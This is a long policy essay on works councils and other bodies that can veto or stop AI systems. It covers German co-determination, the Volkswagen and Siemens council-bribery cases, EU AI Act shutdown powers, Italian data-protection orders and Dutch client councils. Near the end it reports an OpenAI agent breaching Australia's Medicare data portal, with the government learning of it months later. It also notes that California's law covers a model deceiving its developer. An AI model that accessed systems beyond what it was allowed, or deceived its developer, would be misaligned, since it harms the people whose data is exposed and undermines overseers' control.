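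Representatives are also short of time. In their 2026 guide for the Bochum research centre HUMAINE, Ranft and Wannöffel see this problem above all in small and medium-sized companies, where few or no council members are released from their normal jobs. Large councils have more staff but also far more systems to examine. In the talk *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, Siemens works council member Kuttner (2026) counts several hundred funded language-model applications and about 1,500 AI experts at the company worldwide. If examining one application took two working days, examining 300 would take 600 days, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

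The Siemens council divides the work among several committees and uses AI itself. Kuttner showed a prompt for having a language model check the employer's documents against labour, data protection and safety law and name the relevant sections. The council is also developing an automated assessment tool. Using AI this way can save a lot of reading, but the model may cite a rule that doesn't exist and is unlikely to find a defect that the documents don't mention.

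Some works councils manage with little technical knowledge by setting simple rules. *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Grasy, Seibold and Klengel, 2024), a study for the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, examined four companies through interviews and internal documents. In 2019 IBM wanted managers worldwide to use an AI system that suggested pay rises. The German group works council and management held a joint workshop to learn what AI was. The council then used IBM's published principles to demand that a human always make the final decision. At DuPont, the company-wide council banned the use of AI in the personnel system Workday.

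A council can adopt either rule without knowing how the model works, but each has a drawback. DuPont's ban also excludes functions that might have helped employees. IBM's rule protects employees only if managers sometimes depart from the suggestions, and the council would have to compare suggestions with decisions to check whether they do. According to Grasy and colleagues, all four councils had considerable power and their employers accepted them, so weaker councils may not be able to get such rules.

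A council that knows too little about AI can also reject useful systems. Lawyers at CMS, who write for employers, complain that the label "artificial intelligence" often provokes resistance even to useful functions such as automatic meeting minutes. But managers are not necessarily better informed. *Ängste abbauen, Transparenz schaffen* (2023), an article in the personnel managers' magazine Personalführung, reports that people in companies often cannot confidently assess AI's opportunities, risks and economic benefits. Without a council, the decision might therefore rest with managers who know little beyond what the provider has told them.

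Employees still seem to want councils involved. Ranft and Wannöffel cite a representative survey of 2,002 employees in Germany, who trusted works councils more than management, unions or politicians to introduce AI in employees' interests. But the survey measured trust, and employees can trust a council even when it misjudges an AI system.

### What a fact sheet can bring out

A good fact sheet makes the employer think about a system before buying it. Grasy's version has 35 questions, including which human decision the system is meant to support, who will use it, how the employer will evaluate the results and how people could misuse it. The employer also has to state what the system should not be used for, which risks arise when many more people use it, and what risk remains after all precautions. A council member can recognize a vague answer without technical training.

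The sheet is weaker on a system's inner workings. The exemption for bought-in systems covers 13 of the 35 questions. One is whether data from everyday use will improve the system. On a literal reading, the employer could leave this blank even if the provider trains its next model on the questions employees put to the system, so a council should always ask it.

Another question covers whether the data distinguish groups, for example by age or sex, but not whether the system makes more mistakes with one group than another. Suppose the insurer's software correctly scores 950 of 1,000 calls, including 873 of 900 by native speakers but only 77 of 100 by agents with a foreign accent. The overall accuracy of 95 percent does not show that the error rate is 3 percent for the first group and 23 percent for the second.

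An employer can truthfully report "no known risks" whether experts have tested a system thoroughly or nobody has tested it. The council can tell the difference only if it asks who tested the system, on how many cases and for what. Grasy also wants councils to be able to inspect a running system at any time, with a competent employee to show them the settings. An inspection can confirm that the insurer has switched off individual scores, but it won't show how the model handles an accent.

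### Experts for the facts, representatives for the judgement

One reply to the objection that laypeople cannot judge AI is that they don't have to judge its technology. A technical expert can establish how often the call-scoring software is wrong and whom it disadvantages, but has no special authority to decide whether agents should have to live with those errors, because that is not a technical question. Similarly, a surgeon explains the risks of an operation and the patient decides whether to have it.

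This division of labour works well if the expert can measure the risk and the council can understand the result. The council should also help choose what the expert measures. If the expert reports only that the software is right 95 percent of the time, the council can't tell how often it is wrong about agents with an accent. The council doesn't need to know how to run the test, but it needs to ask for separate results for these agents before the test begins.

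The division does not work when experts cannot agree on the facts. Suppose a hospital's dosing software makes 500 recommendations a day. One expert estimates that it makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 recommendations, and another estimates once in a million. The first rate implies about 18 dangerous errors a year, and the second about one every five and a half years. A council could reasonably reject the software on the first estimate and accept it on the second, so its decision depends almost entirely on which expert it believes. Grasy acknowledges that risk ratings are estimates and that employer and council will repeatedly disagree about them.

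### What staff notice and what they cannot see

People who work with a system every day also know things an outside expert doesn't. Grasy calls employees the experts on their own work because they know where mistakes happen and where a person has to step in. An agent may notice, for example, that the scoring software counts the time a customer spends looking for a policy number as the agent's idle time. A technical test could easily miss this if the testers used recordings without such pauses.

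Participants in Köhne and colleagues' study had seen AI affect departments differently and change over time, even after a pilot. A council can follow such changes by asking staff regularly. Grasy recommends a short questionnaire that records whether conditions have improved or worsened in nine categories, including stress and independence at work. He also advises councils to check employees' demands before adopting them, since people may blame the software for a manager's decision.

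Staff are much less likely to notice unequal treatment that shows up only in comparisons between groups. An employee sees their own low score but not that colleagues with the same accent get low scores too. The council can discover this only if the employer compares scores by accent and shares the results.

Rare, severe harms are the hardest to judge, because there may be no sign of them until someone is seriously hurt. Suppose the dosing software makes one dangerous error in 10,000 recommendations, and the hospital runs a pilot with 1,000. There is a 90 percent chance that the pilot will include no dangerous errors. The doctors would then truthfully report that they had seen no problem, and the council might take this as evidence that the software is safe. The pilot would need about 30,000 recommendations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. In normal use, an error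 would occur every 20 days on average, and staff might not recognise any of them until one kills a patient.

An expert can find such errors with far fewer cases by choosing the dangerous ones, such as children or patients with failing kidneys. Kuttner would like the law to give councils protected spaces to try out AI before deciding on it, and to require a demonstration and then a pilot before full use. The trial spaces would help most if experts could use them to provoke failures. At present the Act entitles the council to an expert but doesn't require the provider to let that expert test its model.

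Even an expert with access may not think of a failure that has so far occurred only at another company. As with the haulage firm's accidents, someone would have to compare many workplaces, and public authorities are better placed to do that than a council. Klengel (2026), writing from the union side in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, says that councils do their best to limit AI's risks, but that standards above company level will be indispensable in the medium term.

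## Whether representatives are independent and speak for those affected

A works council must be willing to refuse an AI system if necessary, as well as able to judge it. Its members may be unwilling if the employer has paid them well, or if the staff benefit from a system that harms other people. Most German establishments have no works council.

### Volkswagen's secret bonuses

In 2005 it emerged that Volkswagen had been secretly paying its most powerful employee representative. Klaus Volkert had chaired the works councils of the Wolfsburg plant, the company and the whole group, and also sat on the supervisory board. The facts come from BGH's *5 StR 521/08* (2009), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for criminal cases. In 1994 Volkert complained to the chief executive that some newly hired managers earned too much compared with other executives and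 himself. The personnel director, Peter Hartz, responded by giving him an annual bonus tied to the company's operating result. Hartz bypassed the commission that set council members' pay and did not inform the rest of the management board. Volkert received eleven bonuses up to 2004, totalling 1.95 million euros before tax.

Volkswagen also paid almost 400,000 euros to Volkert's lover under a contract that required no work. Gebauer, a personnel manager, charged the company about 1.2 million euros for private trips, jewellery and prostitutes as council expenses. On business trips, Volkert also handed out favours as council chair by choosing which council colleagues could visit prostitutes at Volkswagen's expense.

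Volkert received a prison sentence of two years and nine months, and Gebauer a suspended one-year sentence. Hartz, who admitted approving the payments to Volkert, received a suspended two-year sentence and a fine, Just Auto reports.

It is less clear what Volkswagen got for its money. According to The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed*, the bonuses were meant to keep Volkert and other union representatives voting with management on strategic decisions. The trial court found that Hartz wanted to keep Volkert's goodwill, but that the bonuses did not influence Volkert's work as chair. But criminal courts must resolve doubts in the defendant's favour, and a chair who wants to keep a bonus may side with management without being asked. Even if Volkert never gave way, employees who learned of the money could no longer trust the agreements the council had signed.

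An employer that needs a council's consent to deploy AI could be tempted to make such payments. The bonuses averaged about 177,000 euros, while the insurer would lose 800,000 euros if its note-writing assistant were delayed by 20 weeks. A council decides by majority, so paying the chair doesn't guarantee the result, but an experienced chair can often persuade colleagues who know less about the software.

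### How Siemens funded a rival to the union

Volkswagen paid a representative whom employees had already elected, while Siemens, the industrial group, used money to influence who got elected. BGH's *1 StR 220/09* (2010) describes a plan that began after the 1988 supervisory board election, when members of the union IG Metall held all the employee seats. In 1990 senior managers agreed with Wilhelm Schelsky, who chaired the works council in Erlangen, to weaken the union by building up a competitor, the AUB, whose full name described its members as independent employees.

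Schelsky left Siemens and set up a consulting firm, which billed the company for services it never provided. The money paid for the AUB's offices, advertising and election material. Siemens paid 26.2 million marks (about 13.4 million euros) by 2000 and another 30.3 million euros from 2001 to 2006. Schelsky sent the later invoices to the private address of a Siemens executive, Johannes Feldmayer. Internal auditors objected to the invoices at the end of 2005, but Feldmayer got them to drop the matter.

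Siemens got more for its money than Volkswagen apparently did. The AUB could not have survived without the payments. Schelsky worked with personnel managers to find suitable candidates, who learned that standing for the AUB could help their careers. Where the AUB had council seats, Siemens made many agreements that gave it considerable economic advantages. It is unclear from the judgment what employees lost through these agreements. Some may have preferred the AUB to the union on its merits, but they did not know that their employer was paying for its campaign.

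In 2008 the trial court sentenced Schelsky to four and a half years in prison and gave Feldmayer a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. The Federal Court of Justice later set aside Schelsky's sentence and sent the case back for resentencing, but upheld convictions for fraud and tax offences. The fraud was against Siemens, because Schelsky had spent some of the money on sports sponsorship and private purposes instead of the AUB.

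The law professor Rieble writes in *Strafbare Arbeitgeberfinanzierung gelber Arbeitnehmervereinigungen* that an employer may think it sensible to support "moderate forces" among employee representatives, but runs a high legal risk in doing so. IG Metall (2009), the union the scheme targeted, notes that Germany had never had a comparable trial. A company that wanted easy consent for AI would find supporting friendly representatives more useful than giving one chair a bonus, since a friendly majority can approve one system after another.

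### What a council member may earn

Volkswagen's later payments to council members were known within the company. BGH's *6 StR 133/22* (2023) concerns four members whose pay between 2011 and 2016, according to the trial court, cost the company over 4.5 million euros more than the law allowed. The chair of the company-wide council, who also sat on the supervisory board, earned up to 17,000 euros a month and received annual bonuses of up to 560,000 euros. *Die neue Betriebsratsvergütung* (Goecke and Vogel, 2024), a law firm presentation, puts the highest total at 750,000 euros a year.

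Four personnel executives stood trial for granting this pay. The regional court in Braunschweig acquitted them in 2021 because they had believed, partly on the word of advisers, that the pay was lawful. On 10 January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals and ordered a new trial. It held that executives who overpay a council member can be guilty of criminal breach of trust. The office is unpaid, and members keep the wage they would have earned in their old job. The employer has to set that wage by comparing the member with colleagues who had similar work and qualifications when the member took office. The chair had trained as a clerk and worked in assembly, so the company could not compare the chair with top managers merely because they negotiated as equals.

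Goecke and Vogel report that critics called the ruling scandalous and a danger to competitiveness. A reasonable objection behind this criticism is that the pay limits will deter some capable people from serving. The court also excluded qualifications that members acquire in office from the pay calculation, unless they relate to the members' previous work. A fitter who spends ten years learning to assess AI systems for the council still earns a fitter's wage, while the manager they negotiate with may earn several times as much. But if the employer could reward expertise as it saw fit, it could also reward members for agreeing with it. Parliament amended the pay rules in 2024, and the employer and council may now agree on a procedure for choosing the comparable colleagues. This gives both sides more certainty, but it leaves the decision with the two parties whose closeness is the problem.

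### When staff and company want the same thing

Representatives may also side with the company without being paid to. The Act requires a works council to cooperate with the employer for the good of the employees and the establishment, and doesn't mention customers or the public. Suppose the insurer buys software that wrongly rejects some customers' claims, and promises not to cut jobs if the council agrees to it. A council that agrees is doing what its voters elected it to do, but nobody represents the customers.

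Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows why it matters whether representatives are independent and speak for those affected. The company sold about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. American authorities made this public in September 2015. The fraud harmed buyers and people who breathed the exhaust, while the sales supported jobs.

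The fraud happened even though few companies gave employees more influence. Employees had the usual half of the seats on the supervisory board, and they also benefited from a special law that requires a two-thirds majority of the board to build or relocate a plant. According to the 2009 judgment, management also involved the company-wide council in decisions beyond normal council work.

The public record contains much more about what managers did than about what employee representatives knew. Courts in Germany and the United States have convicted managers and engineers, but neither these convictions nor the civil settlements reveal whether any representative had heard of the software before 2015. Volkswagen's former chief executive Martin Winterkorn agreed to pay the company 11.2 million euros, and Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, agreed to pay 4.1 million. Insurance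 Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) reports that the deal also freed most other executives from liability, and that Volkswagen failed to tell its shareholders this before they voted. The Federal Court of Justice struck down part of their approval for this reason. Settlements like this reduce the chance that a court will hear evidence on who else knew.

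If representatives knew about the danger and kept quiet, they put jobs before the public. If they did not know, that is no evidence of disloyalty, but the public was just as exposed, because even unusually strong representation failed to alert people who could have objected. In either case, the works council could not have used its right over monitoring technology, because the software did not monitor employees. Employee members of the supervisory board have the same duties to the company as shareholder members, as the court confirmed in Volkert's case.

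The interests of staff and outsiders sometimes coincide. Nurses have to treat patients harmed by a faulty dosing program and may get the blame, so a hospital's employee representatives have their own reasons to object. The public can rely on them in cases like this, but much less where staff don't see the harm and share in the profits.

### Workplaces without a council

Most workplaces have no council to represent their employees. Only 7 percent of establishments have one, and the share of private-sector employees with a council has fallen from one in two in 1996 to one in three, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports. The current figures imply that establishments with a council have, on average, six to seven times as many employees as those without. The veto therefore mainly protects people in large workplaces.

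Recent rulings on food delivery show how software can affect who gets a works council. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *7 ABR 26/24* (2026) concerns a company with two kinds of delivery area. In "hub cities", coordinators in an office approve holidays, revise shift plans and decide on warnings and dismissals. "Remote cities" have only couriers, who communicate with the company mainly through an app. In March 2023 the couriers in one remote city elected a works council. The company challenged the election, arguing that the area was not an establishment.

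On 28 January 2026 the Federal Labour Court agreed that the area could not have its own council. To have one, a part of a business needs at least some management of its own, although the managers may work elsewhere. Here the same coordinators were responsible for three delivery areas, and none of them for this one alone. The couriers' council and the hub's council both argued that a shared interest among the couriers should be enough. The judges replied that employees in a group don't all want the same thing, and that under this test the boundaries of an establishment would shift whenever their views changed. A council also needs to negotiate with someone who has the power to decide.

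An employer has two weeks to challenge an election result, and it was unclear whether the employee who signed this challenge had been authorised in time. The court sent that question back to the regional court, so the election remained in dispute.

The couriers may still have some representation as part of a larger establishment, though the court did not decide whether that would be the hub or the head office. Having no establishment of their own may make little difference for the app, since the company-wide council would probably be responsible for a single system covering all cities anyway. But it also means the couriers send no delegates to that council, and their votes may count for little among a larger workforce with other concerns.

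Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, explains that whether a site can elect a works council depends on where human managers exercise authority, and that instructions from an app are no substitute. A company that automates local management can therefore remove the basis for a local council. heise online's *Federal Labor Court* reports that the Bundesrat had already asked for a new definition of an establishment and better protection for councils that are just forming. The states feared that companies would use digital structures to keep councils out. Lieferando's *Betriebsverfassungsgesetz modernisieren und an das digitale Zeitalter anpassen* (2024), the delivery company's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, also calls for changes to the Works Constitution Act, but to make procedures faster and more flexible.

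### What the safeguards have achieved

Employees can vote out representatives who serve them badly, but only if they find out. Volkert remained chair throughout the ten years of secret bonuses. Three eligible voters or a union represented in the establishment can also challenge an election, but like the employer they have only two weeks to do so, and Siemens hid its payments for about sixteen years.

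Protection from dismissal helps council members resist threats from an employer, but it does not stop the employer from influencing them with bonuses, because a member who accepts one has no wish to leave. An employer cannot dismiss a member with ordinary notice during the term of office or for a year afterwards. Dismissal without notice requires serious grounds and the council's consent, which a court can replace. Courts examine accusations against members closely. In February 2026 the Landesarbeitsgericht München (2026) found no reason to remove a member over alleged fraud with working hours and expenses. The member had probably broken the rules by leaving lunches out of an expense claim, but had done so openly. The decision was not yet final.

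The Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, to obstruct a council, interfere with its election, or favour or disadvantage its members because of their office. Prosecutors can act only if an eligible party files a complaint, such as the council, the employer or a union represented in the establishment. This can work against obstruction, since the council is the victim. In favouritism cases, the employer has paid the money and the council's chair may have received it, so often only a union has a reason to complain.

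This offence contributed little in the two big cases, and none of the convictions that stood rested on harm to the employees. In the Volkswagen case, the Federal Court of Justice struck out the convictions for favouring a council member because it held that the two company officers who signed the complaint had no power to do so. It left the convictions for breach of trust, an offence that protects the company's money. In the Siemens case, the court confirmed that secretly funding a list of candidates is criminal interference in an election, but Schelsky's remaining convictions were for fraud and tax offences.

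An outside union has its own income from members and can complain, challenge elections and sue without depending on the employer. IG Metall had a strong motive to expose the AUB, though as a competitor it was not neutral. Union membership alone does not guarantee independence, since the representatives whom Volkswagen treated generously included union members.

Ordinary accounting controls achieved more at Volkswagen than any of these rules. In 2004, after Gebauer drew attention by appearing drunk in a Berlin hotel, Hartz reintroduced a second signature on council expenses and banned receipts that Gebauer wrote himself. Travel spending fell by 85 percent.

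### Staff and trustees at AI companies

Employees of an AI company usually understand its systems better than any customer's works council could. But some own shares, which give them a stake in the company's success much as Volkert's bonus did for him. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 5 percent, an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000.

Some employees speak up despite their financial interests. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. However, an international slowdown would also restrain competitors, so it might cost the signatories' employers less than stopping alone. Demanding that their own company withdraw its most profitable model would be a harder test of their independence. The letter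 has no legal force. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* reports that US technology workers are also joining unions. A union could bargain for a veto, as the dockworkers did, but staff would hold it, rather than users or the public.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check on the company that does not depend on its staff. The trust elects a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026). Its trustees cannot directly hold company stock, so they have less reason than shareholders to put profit first. But the company can amend the trust's power, and a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

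Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more like employee seats on a German supervisory board than like a works council. It can elect directors who oversee the company, but this does not give it the power to withhold consent to a particular system. A borrower who loses a loan because of an error by Anthropic's model has no vote on who the trustees are and no right to make them act.

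## Who can already order an AI system shut down

A borrower who loses a loan because of a faulty AI system can get the system shut down only by persuading the company, a regulator or a court. In the European Union, regulators' powers over AI now come mainly from the AI Act, whose timetable the EU changed in July 2026. Authorities can already order some systems off the market, but the Act's rules requiring companies to stop their own systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

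### The operator's stop button

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that evaluates employees or checks creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them while they run. These people must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, according to the text on activemind.legal. The safe state matters because a sudden stop can be dangerous. If software that controls an infusion pump is stopped, for example, it must not leave the pump running at the last dose it set.

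The provider builds in the means to stop the system, but the deployer decides who may use it. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. An insurer might therefore have to switch off its scoring software if it learned that the software marked down agents with a foreign accent. But the insurer would make that judgement itself, and it would also bear the cost of switching the software off.

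Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including evaluating employees, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital's dosing software would probably belong to the second group. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

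Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of its scoring software before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption could therefore last for years, though software that receives a new model every few months may lose it soon. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

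### Orders from a national authority

Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives power over AI systems to market surveillance authorities, the bodies that take unsafe toys and appliances off the market. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans.

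Such an order can reach much further than a works council's refusal, because it can take the scoring software away from every insurer that uses it. It is also likely to take longer than a Swedish safety stop, since the 15 days begin only after the authority finishes its check. Article 79 sets no deadline for that check, and the system normally keeps running in the meantime.

For now, an authority can use Article 79 against relatively few systems. The recital reproduced by Springlex limits the procedure to high-risk systems, banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules, and the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An authority that found the scoring software unfair to agents with an accent probably could not order it withdrawn for that reason before December 2027. It could act today if the software inferred the agents' moods from their voices, because the Act has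 banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. A ban on systems that create intimate images of real people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026.

### What Germany's law adds

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates electricity and telecommunications networks, became Germany's main market surveillance authority for AI on 29 July 2026. Its remit includes certain AI systems used in worker management, critical infrastructure and education (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), gives the agency the general powers of EU product law and lets it examine systems remotely through programming interfaces.

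The insurer may instead have to deal with BaFin, the financial regulator, which is responsible for AI that an insurance company uses in direct connection with a regulated financial activity. That probably includes software that decides on claims, but it may not include software that scores call-centre staff.

If the insurer appeals, an order from BaFin stays in force, but the law has no equivalent rule for orders from the Federal Network Agency. Under general German administrative law, an appeal normally suspends an order unless the authority declares it immediately enforceable. Without that declaration, the insurer could keep scoring calls until the courts had decided.

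The rules are more lenient for public bodies. An authority cannot fine them, and must normally hear the body that supervises them before acting against them, except in urgent cases. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax office is using AI unlawfully, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to enforce the Act. If they do not agree by the agency's deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which is responsible for the tax office.

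### Chatbots and models are a matter for Brussels

The July regulation gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility under the AI Act for most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside. The AI Office now decides whether to stop a product like ChatGPT, a decision previously left to national authorities. It can order a withdrawal and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but may have to wait up to four months to hear whether it will. National authorities would remain responsible for the insurer's scoring software, because one company makes the product and another makes the model.

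Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission also "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model itself. It can hold talks with the provider first, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

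This power, the only one in the Act aimed at the model itself, became enforceable in August 2026. Withdrawing a model entirely would affect every product built on it, so the Commission has good reason to prefer binding commitments in all but extreme cases.

### Two Italian orders

The best-known orders against AI systems rested on data protection law, which lets authorities stop a company from processing personal data. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. On 30 March, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy within about a day.

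ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks, except through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed online. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased.

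The Garante set out its conditions in April, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th with clearer information about data use, a form for objecting to training on one's data and an age check. Like most refusals by works councils, the order changed the terms on which people used the system but did not end its use.

A chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular in Italy in January 2025, and the consumer alliance Euroconsumers complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek which data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

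The app had disappeared from the Italian app stores a day before the order. Existing users could reportedly keep using it, and the website stayed reachable. The Garante acted faster than it had against OpenAI but achieved less. OpenAI had no office in the EU in 2023 either, so the results differed mainly because OpenAI chose to comply and the app's developer did not.

### How a Dutch court ended SyRI

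SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies on subjects such as benefits, taxes and housing to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups and two writers sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. FNV represented people the system might flag rather than the staff who operated it, so a union can act for people outside the workplace if the law lets it sue on their behalf.

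On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked. They counted this secrecy against the state and did not require the coalition to prove that SyRI made mistakes.

The court declared the legislation non-binding, which removed SyRI's legal basis. The government stopped using the system and announced in April that it would not appeal. The shutdown was permanent, but the lawsuit had taken almost two years and the legislation dated from 2014. The judgment did not forbid algorithmic fraud detection in general, and Parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing between authorities, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

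### American bills and state laws

In the United States, several bills would let the federal government block advanced AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious ones. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

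The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As under Section 87, the product could not be used until another party consented, but that party would be the government rather than the people affected.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

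Proposals from the autumn have made little visible progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators expected neither Kennedy's bill nor Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence to advance. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three bills Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

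*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the state laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's law, which starts in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for large developers and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). These duties can reveal a danger, but officials would need another law to have the model stopped.

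### Who can start a procedure

| Power | Who can start it | Who decides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button and duty to suspend (Articles 14 and 26) | Deployer | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Order against a system (Article 79) | Authority, on its own or after a complaint | National authority | August 2026 |
| Order against a system whose provider also made the model (Article 75) | AI Office, on its own, after a complaint or at a national authority's request | AI Office | August 2026 |
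| Request concerning a model (Article 93) | Commission | Commission | August 2026 |
| Data protection order | Authority, on its own or after a complaint | Data protection authority | May 2018 |
| Lawsuit | Affected people, and associations where the law allows | Court | Depends on the claim |

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, including a patient, a union or a works council, can complain. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency must run an easy-to-use complaints system and pass each complaint to the responsible authority. The agency's coordination centre must also involve unions and civil society regularly. None of these rules entitles anyone to have an AI system stopped. Data protection law goes somewhat further. It lets people sue an authority that does not tell them within three months how their complaint is progressing.

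Since 27 July 2026, approved consumer organisations have also been able to enforce the EU's AI Act through collective lawsuits. Once the Act's rules for credit-scoring systems apply, a consumer organisation could ask a court to stop a lender from using an unlawful one. It would have to prove a breach of the law, whereas a German works council only has to show that a system can monitor employees and that the council has not consented to it.

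People outside the workplace can complain or sue, but unlike a works council, they cannot withhold consent. If a borrower objects to a credit-scoring system, for example, the system keeps running until an authority or a court agrees with the borrower.

### Copies that no order can reach

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Italian order, for anyone to download and use. The order concerned DeepSeek's own processing of data, so it did not affect people who ran the model on their own computers. Even with a broader order, an authority can make a provider take the files off its website and ask other sites to do the same, but it cannot recall copies from machines it does not know about.

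According to a recital in the EU's July regulation, when people misuse an image generator despite its safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

Organisations that use a downloaded model are easier to reach. The insurer has offices, customers and a regulator, so an authority could order it to stop using the model even if thousands of copies remained elsewhere. The AI Act still covers a system published under an open-source licence if its use is high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules (Article 2(12), reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For models with published weights, orders against individual deployers may be the only ones that still work. A works council can already obtain such an order against its own employer.

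### Problems that authorities hear of too late

An authority can only stop a system if it knows something is wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

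For roughly three months, the Australian government could not have responded to the breach, whatever powers it had. That is about four times the 15 working days a European operator gets to comply with an order under Article 79. Shortening the procedure would have made little difference in a case like this.

Reporting deadlines help only if they cover the incident. California's law defines a critical safety incident mainly as one in which a model causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in with minor effects might not count, so the 15-day deadline might not apply. People insured through Medicare could not have filed a complaint in time either, because they could not have known about the breach before their government did.

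## What a stakeholder veto over AI outside the workplace would look like

*Participatory AI* (2025) points out that neither the EU's data protection law nor its AI Act yet creates the conditions for participation. But Dutch law already lets some people outside the workplace refuse certain decisions in advance. Care institutions in the Netherlands need the consent of a council of clients for some of their policies, and schools need the consent of a council in which parents and pupils hold half the seats. Both laws predate ChatGPT, but they show that many of the mechanisms of labour law can work for people who are not employees.

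### Care clients and parents who can refuse

The Dutch care law, the *Wet medezeggenschap cliënten zorginstellingen 2018* (wetten.nl), requires most institutions to set up a client council if more than ten people normally provide care there. The institution needs the council's consent for its general policy on quality, safety and hygiene, among other things. A hospital's client council might be able to block dosing software that keeps no record of the doctors who use it, which a German hospital's works council cannot do. The Dutch hospital could reply, however, that a single program is not a "general policy".

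A client council that refuses has to give reasons. The institution can then ask a three-member committee for permission. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the third. The committee applies almost the same test that a judge applies to refusals by Dutch works councils. Like a works council, the client council has one month to declare an unauthorised decision void.

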